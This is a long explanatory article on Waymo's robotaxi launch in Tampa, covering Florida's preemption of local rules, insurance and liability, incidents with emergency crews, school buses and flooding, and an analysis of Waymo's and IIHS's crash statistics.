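St. Petersburg's council can study rules for driverless cars, but neither it nor Tampa's council can impose them. Section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes bars local governments from placing "any tax, fee, for-hire vehicle requirement, or other requirement" on autonomous vehicles or on whoever operates them. Lawyers call this state preemption. The legislature's stated aim, in the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024), is uniform law throughout the state.

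The words "other requirement" make the ban very broad. Without them, Tampa might have been able to set rules unrelated to fares or taxi permits, such as requiring a company to remove a stalled car within 15 minutes. As written, the ban appears to prohibit such a rule just as it prohibits a tax.

Robotaxis still have to obey the ordinary rules of the road. Council chairman Alan Clendenin said in December 2025 that the state regulates these services, and FOX 13 reported that he added that Waymo "will conform with our rules" for operating on the roads. He was right if he meant speed limits, closed streets and other rules that apply to every driver. The statute prohibits local rules written only for driverless cars.

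### What Florida requires of a driverless car

Florida allows a fully autonomous vehicle, meaning one whose driving system can work without a human operator, to use the state's roads whether or not anyone is aboard, and nobody needs a license to operate it. Section 316.85 does not require a company to get a permit, submit test results or obtain a city's consent first. Waymo could therefore decide for itself when to remove the specialists from its cars in Tampa.

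Section 319.145, the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles* (2024), sets conditions for the car itself. It must have federal safety certification where federal law requires it and be capable of obeying Florida's traffic laws. If the driving system fails and can't continue, a fully autonomous car must be able to reach a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop with its hazard lights on. This rule is sensible on a quiet street, but it also seems to allow a car to stop in a traffic lane with an ambulance behind it.

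Florida's traffic law treats the driving system as the car's operator whenever the system is on, even if a person is in the car. A passenger in the back seat is therefore not responsible for how a Waymo drives. A separate provision allows a person to drive an empty car remotely, but Waymo says it does not drive its cars this way.

Robotaxi networks otherwise come under the state law for ride-hailing companies, except for provisions that could only apply to a human driver. A separate state law, section 627.749, sets their insurance requirements. Under the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicles; insurance requirements* (2025), a robotaxi that is logged on to its network or giving a ride needs at least $1 million of liability coverage for death, injury and property damage. It also needs personal injury protection, which pays some medical costs regardless of fault, and coverage for crashes with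 uninsured drivers. The car's owner, the network or both together can buy the policy.

The trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2019) gave the same $1 million figure when the rule was new, so inflation has been reducing its value for seven years. Lifetime care for one badly injured person can cost more than that. The gap matters less with Waymo, whose parent company could pay a large judgment, than it would with a small startup.

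### How the law changed between 2012 and 2026

Florida passed its first autonomous vehicle law in 2012, when these cars were still experiments. The Florida Senate's *Operation of vehicles equipped with autonomous technology on roads for testing purposes* (2013) set early rules for road tests and required financial responsibility. The law also kept a person answerable for the driving. After amendments in 2016, the Florida House's *Autonomous vehicles; operation* defined the operator as whoever switched on the technology, even if that person was not in the car.

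The Florida legislature rewrote the state's law on driverless cars in 2019. It made the driving system the car's legal operator, dropped the need for a licensed human, and added the insurance rule and the ban on local requirements. The ban took away Tampa's power to set its own rules six years before Waymo announced that it was coming.

The main section has not changed since. None of the laws in the Senate transportation committee's *2026 Summary of Legislation Passed* (2026) deals with autonomous vehicles. The Florida Senate's *SB 1258* (2026) would have required a licensed person aboard any autonomous vehicle that delivered goods to a home or business. A related House bill, the Florida Legislature's *HB 1469* (2026), would have required a licensed person aboard for certain activities. Both bills died on March 13 without a committee vote.

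A bill that would have helped the industry, the Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026), died the same day. It would have limited the liability of companies that make or develop driving systems and restricted punitive damages against them. A large transportation package came closest to passing. It would have made it a felony to shoot at or damage an autonomous vehicle, according to the Florida Senate staff's analysis, and would have required that a person be able to take control of a delivery robot. The Senate passed it 35 to 1 and the House 87 to 23, but the two chambers passed different versions and never agreed on one, according to the Florida Senate's *CS/CS/CS/SB 1220* (2026). Judging by their summaries, none of these bills would have given cities back any power over robotaxis.

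### If a Waymo runs a red light in Ybor City

Suppose that an empty Waymo runs a red light in Ybor City, Tampa's nightlife district, and knocks down a cyclist.

The offense is the same as for any other car, but under the law the "operator" is the software, which can't sign a ticket or pay a fine. Section 316.85 does not specify who should receive the ticket instead. Waymo's representative told the Hillsborough planning board in May that its cars can get citations, so the company would presumably accept the ticket and pay the fine.

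A fine that would hurt an individual driver would mean nothing to Alphabet. The risk of losing a license after repeated violations deters human drivers more, but that risk is missing here. Under the Florida Senate's *Exemption* (2023), the state's chapter on driver's licenses does not apply to a fully autonomous car running without a human operator.

The $1 million policy would apply to the cyclist's injuries and broken bicycle if Waymo is liable. It probably would be, but the statute makes the driving system the operator only under traffic law, which doesn't settle who is to blame in a lawsuit. The cyclist's lawyer might argue that Waymo was negligent or that its software was a defective product. The attorney Smatko (2026) writes in *Personal Injury Claims Involving Autonomous Vehicles in Florida* that there were no reported Florida decisions on injuries from fully autonomous vehicles as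 of June 18, 2026.

Suing the carmaker would be harder. Public.Law's *Exemption from liability for manufacturer when third party converts vehicle* shows that the original manufacturer isn't liable for defects caused when another company converts its car into an autonomous one. Jaguar would be liable for defective brakes it had built, but not for a defective sensor Waymo had added.

Paying the cyclist doesn't fix the software, but NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, can investigate a defect and oversee a recall. The state might also have some grounds to act. Section 319.145 requires the car to be "capable" of obeying traffic law, and a car that kept running red lights would arguably not meet that requirement, though running one red light would hardly prove that.

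The city council could not suspend the service, order a change to the software or put a specialist back in the car. It could ask Waymo for an explanation, send what the police found to NHTSA, and ask Florida's legislators to change the law. The legislature's 2026 regular session had ended in March, so unless it held a special session, it could not consider a change until 2027.

### What the city can still do

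Tampa can talk to the companies, as its mobility director said it would, and a company that wants to expand has some reason to stay on good terms with the city. Training for emergency crews, like the session Waymo held in February, also depends on the companies' goodwill, because section 316.85 does not require it.

The city can also keep a log of stalled Waymos. The ban on local rules should not prevent this, because a log requires nothing of the company. The city may need one, since police crash records are likely to become less complete. In 2026 the Florida Legislature passed *SB 488*, which would raise the threshold for reporting a crash to the police from $500 to $2,000 in property damage. Subject to the governor's approval, the change was to take effect on October 1, two weeks before Waymo opened to everyone in Tampa. More minor crashes would then go unreported, whether a person or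 a computer was driving. Anyone who compared police-reported crashes before and after Waymo's arrival could mistake the effect of the new threshold for safer driving.

Street design is probably the city's most useful power. Tampa can mark pickup bays, retime traffic signals, or close a street to all cars on a busy night, and these changes apply to robotaxis as they do to other cars. But some main roads, such as Dale Mabry Highway, belong to the state. A 2023 law, the Florida Senate's *Autonomous vehicle grading standards for roads on State Highway System* (2025), requires the state transportation department to work with local partners and the industry on standards for grading state highways by how well they suit autonomous vehicles. The city can advise on those standards, but the department sets them.

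Tampa International Airport has more power than the city because the ban on local requirements makes an exception for airports and seaports. They may charge robotaxi companies reasonable fees, in line with what similar companies pay, and decide where the cars wait and pick people up. In its talks with Waymo, the airport could insist that pickups happen at a distant curb, but it couldn't charge Waymo ten times what Uber pays. It's less clear whether the airport could refuse robotaxis altogether, since the exception mentions only fees and locations.

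### What Minneapolis tried

A city council can attempt its own rules when state law leaves it room, as in Minneapolis. Waymo was still testing there with people at the wheel in the fall of 2026. In September, four council members proposed that every robotaxi carry a licensed "safety monitor" with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator, according to *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026). The monitors would earn at least the minimum wage. *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (MPR News, 2026) reported that companies would also need a city license and that the rules would start in October 2027.

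Minnesota has no law written for driverless cars. MPR News called this a legal gray area, while Brad Tabke, co-chair of the state House's transportation committee, thought existing law already forbade the cars. A bill to allow them failed in the 2026 session, according to CBS News' *Waymo's future in Twin Cities uncertain* (2026). Robin Wonsley, a council member who supported the measure, said the city needed "something in place" in the meantime.

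The Minneapolis City Council passed the ordinance on October 1 and Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto* (Longworth, 2026) reported the next day. Frey called it a back-door ban and asked instead for "thoughtful regulation for safety," according to *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (MPR News, 2026). The council voted 7 to 5 on October 15 to override the veto, but it needed nine votes. Wonsley promised to try again.

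Waymo had called the proposal a "de facto ban", which is close to the truth for a business built on not paying drivers. There is still a real safety argument for it, because a monitor in the car, unlike remote staff, could brake in time. But people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and a bored monitor on minimum wage may not do as well as Waymo's trained specialists. The sponsors also said openly that they wanted to protect jobs. Council member Jamal Osman said money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley".

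### One state rule or many local ones

The Minneapolis ordinance is one of the better arguments for statewide rules, because a council under pressure from local drivers may write a safety rule that mainly keeps out competitors. Another is that Pinellas County, where Waymo wants to go next, has two dozen municipalities, and a car that needed a monitor in one and a permit in the next would be useless for many trips. Judging driving software also takes engineers and crash data from many cities, and few councils have either.

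The argument for local control is that the city deals with the failures and knows its own streets. Tampa General Hospital is on an island, so a car that stalls on the way to its bridge matters far more than one that stalls in a parking lot. A city council can respond to a problem like that within weeks. Its members also answer to the people stuck in the traffic, while most of Florida's legislators represent places with no robotaxis.

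Local rules for driverless cars don't have to require a monitor in every car. In July, a city council committee in Portland, Oregon, discussed updating the city's permits for autonomous vehicles and capping fleet sizes (Pickar, 2026, *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis*). A cap would let a city see how, for example, 50 cars perform before it had to deal with 500.

The arguments for uniformity are strongest for rules about how the car drives, which should hardly change from city to city, and weaker for rules about pickup spots, parades and hospital approaches. They are also no reason for Florida's single rule to require so little. Section 316.85 doesn't require robotaxi companies to report stalls or to clear a blocked lane within a fixed time. The state could require both of every company and still bar cities from setting their own rules.

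## Emergency crews, school buses and flooded roads

Texas, like Florida, bars its cities from making their own rules for driverless cars, and Waymo was carrying passengers in Austin well before it came to Tampa. Austin's experience therefore gives a fair idea of what can go wrong when a city can do little more than keep records and complain. Austin has good records on blocked ambulances and illegally passed school buses, but there is much less evidence on cars driving into floodwater.

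### The night of the Austin shooting

Early on March 1, 2026, a gunman killed three people and wounded 15 near a bar in downtown Austin. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a nearby street and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. An ambulance commander described this to a city council committee on April 29, according to The Austin Chronicle. A police officer got into the car within a minute and a half of arriving and drove it into a parking garage, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. City officials said the blockage had not affected patients' care.

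Video of that car spread widely online. Another incident a few minutes later got less attention but took longer to resolve. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymos sat in a line at an intersection with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police officers waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote staff.

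The first car seems to have stopped as a precaution. Waymo said in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* that a rider had hailed the car, which found the road blocked, began a U-turn, and yielded when another ambulance appeared during the turn. Stopping for an ambulance is usually right, but a car halfway through a U-turn is across the road, and most human drivers would probably have finished the turn.

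The line of cars had a different problem, failing to move despite several minutes of waving, even though Waymo's published design includes a model for interpreting scenes like an officer directing traffic by hand. William White, an Austin police lieutenant, said driverless cars had struggled with human traffic control since July 2023 and obeyed traffic lights more readily than officers.

A third failure involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that keeps the cars out of an area. Austin expects robotaxi companies to draw one about 1,000 feet around a major emergency, but on March 1 the boundary came late and was much smaller. Better sensors wouldn't have helped, because someone at the company had to learn of the shooting and act on it.

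Austin has logged problems with driverless cars since 2023, and had 248 reports by late April. The reports range from collisions to cars that ignored an officer, and the city doesn't independently verify them. In one of the worst incidents, in October 2025, a Waymo entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurized water.

### The federal warning and what followed

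In a letter to developers of driverless cars, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, signed the letter on July 8, the day of Waymo's Tampa announcement. He wrote that cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

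Morrison's best point was that emergency scenes are too common to count as "edge cases". A city the size of Tampa has ambulances and fire engines on its streets every day, so a company has less reason to ask for patience with them than with a situation its cars might meet once in ten million miles.

The letter called on companies to "immediately focus their resources" on the problem, but set no date for fixing it. The end-of-July deadline was for NHTSA to schedule meetings where it would hear their solutions. Tampa's NewsRadio WFLA wrongly told its audience that companies had to make the changes by then, which would have reassured anyone expecting empty Waymos within weeks.

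The letter named no company or incident. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) mentioned a case in Dallas, where local media said a Waymo had partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building in late May. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) presented Waymo as the letter's target and reported that the company declined to comment. Axios also noted that NHTSA had not opened an investigation into the problem, a step it often takes. Morrison pointed out that human drivers who get in the way risk fines and even jail. He said the agency would use its enforcement powers against companies that ignored serious safety concerns, but did not say what the penalty would be.

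The companies' statements to NHTSA at the meetings don't appear to be public. In late July Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require the agency to set minimum standards for how driverless cars deal with first responders, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

Some states have gone further on their own. California's motor vehicle department issued rules in the spring that would give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from first responders and two minutes to clear their cars from an area that responders have closed, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. Texas planned to require robotaxi companies to get state authorization from the end of May, and to submit a plan for how emergency crews should handle their cars. The state can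 suspend or revoke an authorization. Florida's main statute on driverless cars has no similar requirements.

It is hard to tell what Waymo has changed. Waymo (2024) announced in December 2024 that outside assessors had found its first responder program consistent with industry standards, but the program evidently did not prevent the trouble in Austin. After the shooting, the company gave Austin officials a "detailed and confidential overview" that included planned improvements to its emergency procedures. It did not send anyone to the April meeting, where the public could have heard about the planned improvements.

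Some officials thought things had been getting worse. Jalopnik, citing Wired, reported that Mary Ellen Carroll, head of San Francisco's emergency management department, told NHTSA staff of "backsliding" on problems that Waymo had earlier improved. Jalopnik's article mistakenly places the Austin shooting in San Francisco, so its other details may also be unreliable.

The problem continued into the fall. On the night of Friday, November 20, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix crossed crime scene tape into a blocked intersection, and remote staff guided it out (Christiansen, 2026, *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*). Waymo had suspended its freeway rides nationwide that same week (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*), but the Phoenix incident happened on a city street.

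A single car crossing tape doesn't show how often Waymos do this, and the company gives about half a million rides a week. Its cars may have improved a lot since March, but the incident shows that the July warning had not ended the problem by August.

### How to move a stopped Waymo

No detailed account of the training Waymo gave Tampa's police officers and firefighters seems to be public. It is also unclear whether Hillsborough County's deputies and fire crews, who cover the areas outside the city, took part.

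Waymo's general material gives some idea of what emergency crews would learn. According to Waymo's *First Responders*, a car that detects flashing lights behind it is designed to pull over once it finds a safe place. It can unlock its doors and lower its windows, and staff can talk to passengers through the speakers. Police and fire crews can call a toll-free hotline at any hour, and Waymo can send a team to the scene. An online course from Waymo and GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, covers how to approach a car, get passengers out and disconnect the battery. Anyone who passes the final quiz gets a certificate.

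Disconnecting the battery makes a wreck safer to work on but doesn't clear the road. The Austin officer cleared it by getting in and driving the car. This may not be quite as simple as moving an ordinary car, because the officer first tried to reach a person at Waymo through the car's speaker system. That detail comes from *Philadelphia should use the Waymo testing period to get this right*, an opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer by Amy Witherite, the founder of a law firm and a frequent critic of Waymo.

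Driving the car away works well when there is one car and an officer to spare. Moving five cars would take five officers, or one officer making five trips, when they are all needed for more urgent work. The alternative is to call the hotline, but one caller in San Francisco waited 53 minutes, according to Jalopnik. Its writer, who has trained as a first responder, complained that Waymo's training slides offered little help with an unresponsive car beyond a number to call.

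Witherite asks whether the police officers, firefighters and paramedics who will be on the street have had verifiable training. Tampa could answer this fairly easily by publishing how many people on each shift have completed the course and how long they took to move a car in a drill.

### School buses

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo with nobody at the wheel approached a school bus from a side street in Atlanta. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says there had very likely been similar incidents before, partly because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles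 a week.

In a letter that November, Austin's school district counted 19 times that Waymo cars had illegally passed its school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one case, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

The cause was a feature meant to keep Waymo's cars from holding up buses, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on to make room.

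The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. On November 24, an NHTSA official asked the company whether it had stopped driving at those times or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On December 3, NHTSA formally demanded information, including how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (NHTSA, 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*). With that number, people could work out how often the cars fail, which a count of violations alone can't show. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) began its own inquiry.

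Between November 5 and November 17, Waymo installed new software on all the affected cars so that waiting for a school bus took priority over getting out of its way. No car had to visit a garage. On December 10, Waymo filed a recall covering the 3,067 cars it had already repaired. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

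The school district disagreed, because five of its 19 cases happened after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that the updates were in place. Those five cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because Waymo sent the software to its fleet gradually until November 17, and some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up children. The car then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that may still change.

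The car had acted correctly until remote staff gave it a bad suggestion, which its software accepted. Waymo says the software can reject such suggestions. The December recall had dealt with a different cause of the problem. In a letter of March 31, Senator Edward Markey, who had already questioned the companies about their remote staff, asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance (Markey (2026)). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another case, on March 25, in which a Waymo passed an Austin school bus while children were loading.

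Human drivers often pass school buses illegally too. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus on January 12, one was a Waymo. Cameras on Austin's school buses now record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News. The district gave Waymo 25 tickets between August and early March, which is less than 1% of the passes over that period at the annual rate. But Waymos may also have made up less than 1% of the traffic, so the figures don't show whether they were more or less likely than human drivers to pass a bus illegally.

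Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told the Tribune that people who get a ticket tend not to repeat the violation, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A fleet of cars will collect more tickets than any one person, but these cars run the same software, and the company paid every ticket on time, so it knew about the violations.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether the earlier fix was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymos, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny, a small site that quotes the agency's filing, reports in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo finished the repair on November 17, 2025.

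That may be less bad than it sounds, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months. The period after the repair was longer, so more incidents could have happened then even if each car was doing better. Waymo also says it has had no citations since March. But the repair did not end the problem, though the company had been confident that it would.

Phil Koopman, a safety researcher, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo seemed to have tried two fixes that failed. He suggested that the company could have put safety drivers back in the cars, or used the apps that track school buses to keep away from them. He also asked whether people outside the company should have some say in when it stops driving. Austin's schools asked Waymo to stay off certain streets at 7:30 in the morning, and Waymo refused. Hillsborough's schools could make the same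 request, but Waymo could refuse them too.

The recall covered Waymo's fifth-generation software, and at least some of its Tampa cars are a newer model. The newer cars may handle school buses better, but they will still depend on remote staff in situations their software can't resolve.

### Flooded roads

In 2026 Waymo announced a voluntary recall over software that had reportedly let some of its cars drive into standing water, according to CBS News' *Dallas residents raise safety concerns as Waymo expands*. The company had also halted service in some places because of flooded roads.

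CBS News did not describe the software fault, but the depth of floodwater is hard to judge. Six inches of muddy water can look much like two feet of it, whether seen from the driver's seat or by a sensor on the roof, and lidar detects a flooded street as a flat surface. A car with a detailed map could in principle work out the depth by comparing the height of the water with the height of the road. It is unclear whether Waymo's cars do this.

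Waymo responded mostly by keeping its cars away from floodwater. It told CBS News that it had changed how it operates in intense rain, including "limiting access to areas where flash flooding might occur". This is a sensible precaution because it works even if a car can't judge how deep the water is. But it also means that a long period without a flooded Waymo would not show that the cars had learned to recognize deep water. No figures from before and after the change appear to be public, so it's hard to say whether the precaution has worked.

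It also depends on knowing which streets will flood and when, which is harder in Tampa than in Dallas. Much of Tampa is only a few feet above the bay, and many of its storm drains empty into it. At high tide, seawater can cover the outlets and keep rain from draining. The same storm may therefore flood a street at high tide that was passable a few hours earlier. Very high tides can push water up through the drains on a sunny day, and a hurricane can raise the bay from far away. In September 2024, Hurricane Helene flooded neighborhoods around Tampa Bay while its center stayed well out in the Gulf. A rule that closes streets during intense rain could miss both kinds of flooding, so Waymo would need to monitor tides as well as rain.

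Waymo's public statements on Florida weather are brief. In *Florida's New Way to Ride*, a post about opening its service to everyone in Miami and Orlando, the company says it prepares for "tropical downpours" and works with local safety partners. The post doesn't specify how much rain would stop the service. It also doesn't mention hurricanes, so it doesn't answer Donald Slavik's question about them.

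In December 2025, a three-hour power outage in San Francisco stranded more than a thousand Waymos on dry streets, according to Jalopnik. Most were moving again within minutes, but someone had to come and move about 60 by hand, and calls about stopped cars tied up emergency phone lines. A hurricane could cut Tampa's power for days and flood its roads at the same time.

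## What the crash statistics show

Waymo's main safety argument in Tampa was that its cars crash less often than people do. There is good evidence for this from the cities where the company has driven most, but none from Florida.

In May, Waymo's representative told the Hillsborough planning board that the company's cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. Waymo (2026) had published that figure on March 19, 2026, after more than 170 million miles with nobody at the wheel. According to Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*, the cars had driven those miles by the end of 2025, in markets including Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. In June, Waymo (2026) raised the figure to 94% after adding Atlanta and three more months of driving. In September, Waymo raised it to 95% and reported 82% fewer crashes with injuries of any kind.

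The 68% figure in the Tampa Bay Times' summer guide came from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The study covers fewer miles and a wider range of crashes.

| Analysis by | Reduction | Type of crash | Driverless miles | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 92% | Serious injury or death | 170.7 million | December 2025 |
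| Waymo | 94% | Serious injury or death | Over 220 million | March 2026 |
| Waymo | 95% | Serious injury or death | 271.3 million | June 2026 |
| Waymo | 82% | Any injury | 271.3 million | June 2026 |
| IIHS | 68% | Any crash a person would probably report to police | 50 million | December 2024 |
| IIHS | 81% | Any injury | 50 million | December 2024 |

### How Waymo counts crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of their self-driving cars. They must report any crash in which someone claims an injury or an airbag goes off, whoever was at fault. Waymo had to report a July 2026 crash in Miami Beach, for example, in which another car made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck the front of a stopped Waymo. The cyclist went to the hospital with serious injuries. The description of the crash appears in The Machine Record's *A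 Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting rule in June 2025, so companies no longer have to report some minor collisions that injure nobody. Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its rate of minor damage with that of human drivers, because there are no data on human drivers collected under the same rule. The change should not affect the injury figures.

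Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing its crashes by the miles its cars drove without a person at the wheel. No law requires Waymo to publish that mileage, and no other major robotaxi operator publishes its own, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Nobody outside Tesla can therefore calculate a comparable rate for the Teslas on Tampa's streets.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo makes two adjustments that raise it. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the company adds an estimate of the missing ones. It also gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, because robotaxis spend more time in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often. On data through July 2024, the second adjustment raised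 the injury benchmark by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 crashes per million miles.

The reduction is then a simple calculation:

reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate ÷ human benchmark rate)

Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 crashes, and Waymo had about 185. Those totals work out to 3.8 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.7 for Waymo, which match the 3.77 and 0.67 in the table on Waymo's data page, apart from rounding.

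Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than expected, a reduction of 94.8%, which means that about 58 were expected and three happened. Judging by the rates for each city, two were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix. Chance has a large effect on a count this small, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

With three crashes, the reduction would also be about 92% over 170 million miles and 94% over 220 million. The improvement since March may therefore reflect only another 100 million miles without a fourth crash. Waymo can't classify a crash as serious until it gets the police report, so the count for recent months could still rise.

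In its September post, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. Those claims are too strong, because 841 is the difference between a count and an estimate that depends on how Waymo built the benchmark.

### What the insurance institute did differently

The IIHS researchers removed the robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver wouldn't have reported, rather than trying to estimate how many crashes people fail to report.

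The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from all companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because the car was not on a public road, a person was driving it, or it hadn't really crashed (for example, a parking gate's arm had hit it). They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymos.

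Those 64 crashes over 50 million miles work out to 1.28 per million miles. People driving in the same urban areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a plausible range of 60% to 75%. Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in the rate of injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure, but they counted only 14 such crashes.

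The 68% figure is lower mainly because it includes minor crashes, many of which a Waymo can do little to prevent. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymos ran into the car ahead twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other drivers rear-ended Waymos 13 times, a rate 40% below that for human-driven cars, though this difference could be due to chance. Waymo's newer data have the same pattern. Rear-end collisions account for 88 of its roughly 183 injury crashes. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers.

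The study is a useful check on Waymo, but it isn't fully independent. Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions, and two of the researchers had earlier worked with Waymo's staff on a checklist for such comparisons. I see no sign of favoritism in the method, which counts every uncertain case against the robotaxis.

Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that the study validated the company's earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles. The study supports Waymo's method, but the two analyses cover mostly the same driving, so their agreement adds little new evidence about the cars' safety.

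David Harkey, president of IIHS, said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He also wanted better federal data. Reading every crash description by hand won't be practical once there are many thousands.

### How much depends on the benchmark

Most of the 82% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would remain without Waymo's two adjustments. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%. Without the adjustment for location, it would be about 77%, assuming that this adjustment is still as large as it was in 2024. Without either, it would be about 66%.

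The human benchmark matters much more when someone applies the 82% reduction to a new city. Waymo's injury rate is fairly steady, from 0.52 crashes per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rate varies much more, from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles. The institute's human injury rate for San Francisco is just 1.27, partly because it includes Oakland and other nearby areas and doesn't correct for unreported crashes. Waymo has published no benchmark for Tampa, so there is no particular reason to expect a reduction of 82% there rather than 65%.

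Another objection is that the human drivers in these comparisons include people who are drunk, texting or speeding. Waymo replies that its cars share the road with these drivers. That's a fair answer if the question is whether the roads as a whole get safer. But as Teoh and colleagues point out, being safer than the average driver doesn't make a car "safe", and someone could reasonably want it to be as safe as a careful driver.

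The safety benefit in Tampa depends largely on whose driving the Waymos replace. Replacing a drunk person's drive home from Ybor City would do much more good than replacing an experienced Uber driver's trip on a weekday morning. Waymo says there are no public data for comparing its cars with taxis or ride-hailing drivers across the same range of crashes. It cites research with the insurer Swiss Re that compared 25 million miles of Waymo driving with that of people in newer cars. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims, so the age of other people's cars probably explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

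Waymos sometimes drive with nobody inside, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to get hurt. Of the 64 Waymos in the institute's sample, 31 were empty. But Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag are also down by 82%.

Only two of those 64 crashes happened on wet roads. Human drivers in the same cities also crashed mostly on dry roads, so the comparison is fair, but it provides little evidence about driving in a Tampa thunderstorm. Of Waymo's five areas, Atlanta probably has the rainfall most like Tampa's, and it supplied about 3% of the miles. Waymo also combines all its driverless miles to date, so the averages include older hardware and software than some of the cars now in Tampa use.

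### How many miles Tampa would need

Waymo's data include no Florida miles. All 271.3 million miles come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo had opened its service to everyone in Miami and Orlando by April, but neither city appears in the comparison. Waymo has left out cities with few miles before, such as Atlanta in 2025. Tampa could not have contributed any miles, because the data end on June 30, eight days before the July announcement.

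Testing the claim in Tampa itself would take about 2 million miles of driving if injury crash rates there match the averages from the other cities, which are 3.77 per million miles for people and 0.67 for Waymo's cars. Over that distance, people would have seven or eight injury crashes and Waymo's cars one or two. If Waymo's cars crashed as often as people, they would have only about a 2% chance of two or fewer such crashes, so a count that low would be convincing evidence that they crash less often. At the 0.67 rate, they would have roughly an 85% chance of a count that low.

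If Tampa is more like Phoenix, where people crash less, a similar test would need a little over 5 million miles. If Waymo's cars were only 20% better than people in Tampa, it would take nearly 50 million miles to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference.

In early 2026, Waymo's 3,000 cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 1,300 miles each. At that rate, 100 cars in Tampa would drive 2 million miles in about 15 weeks. Tampa could therefore have useful local evidence on injuries within about a year, if Waymo published the city's miles and crashes separately.

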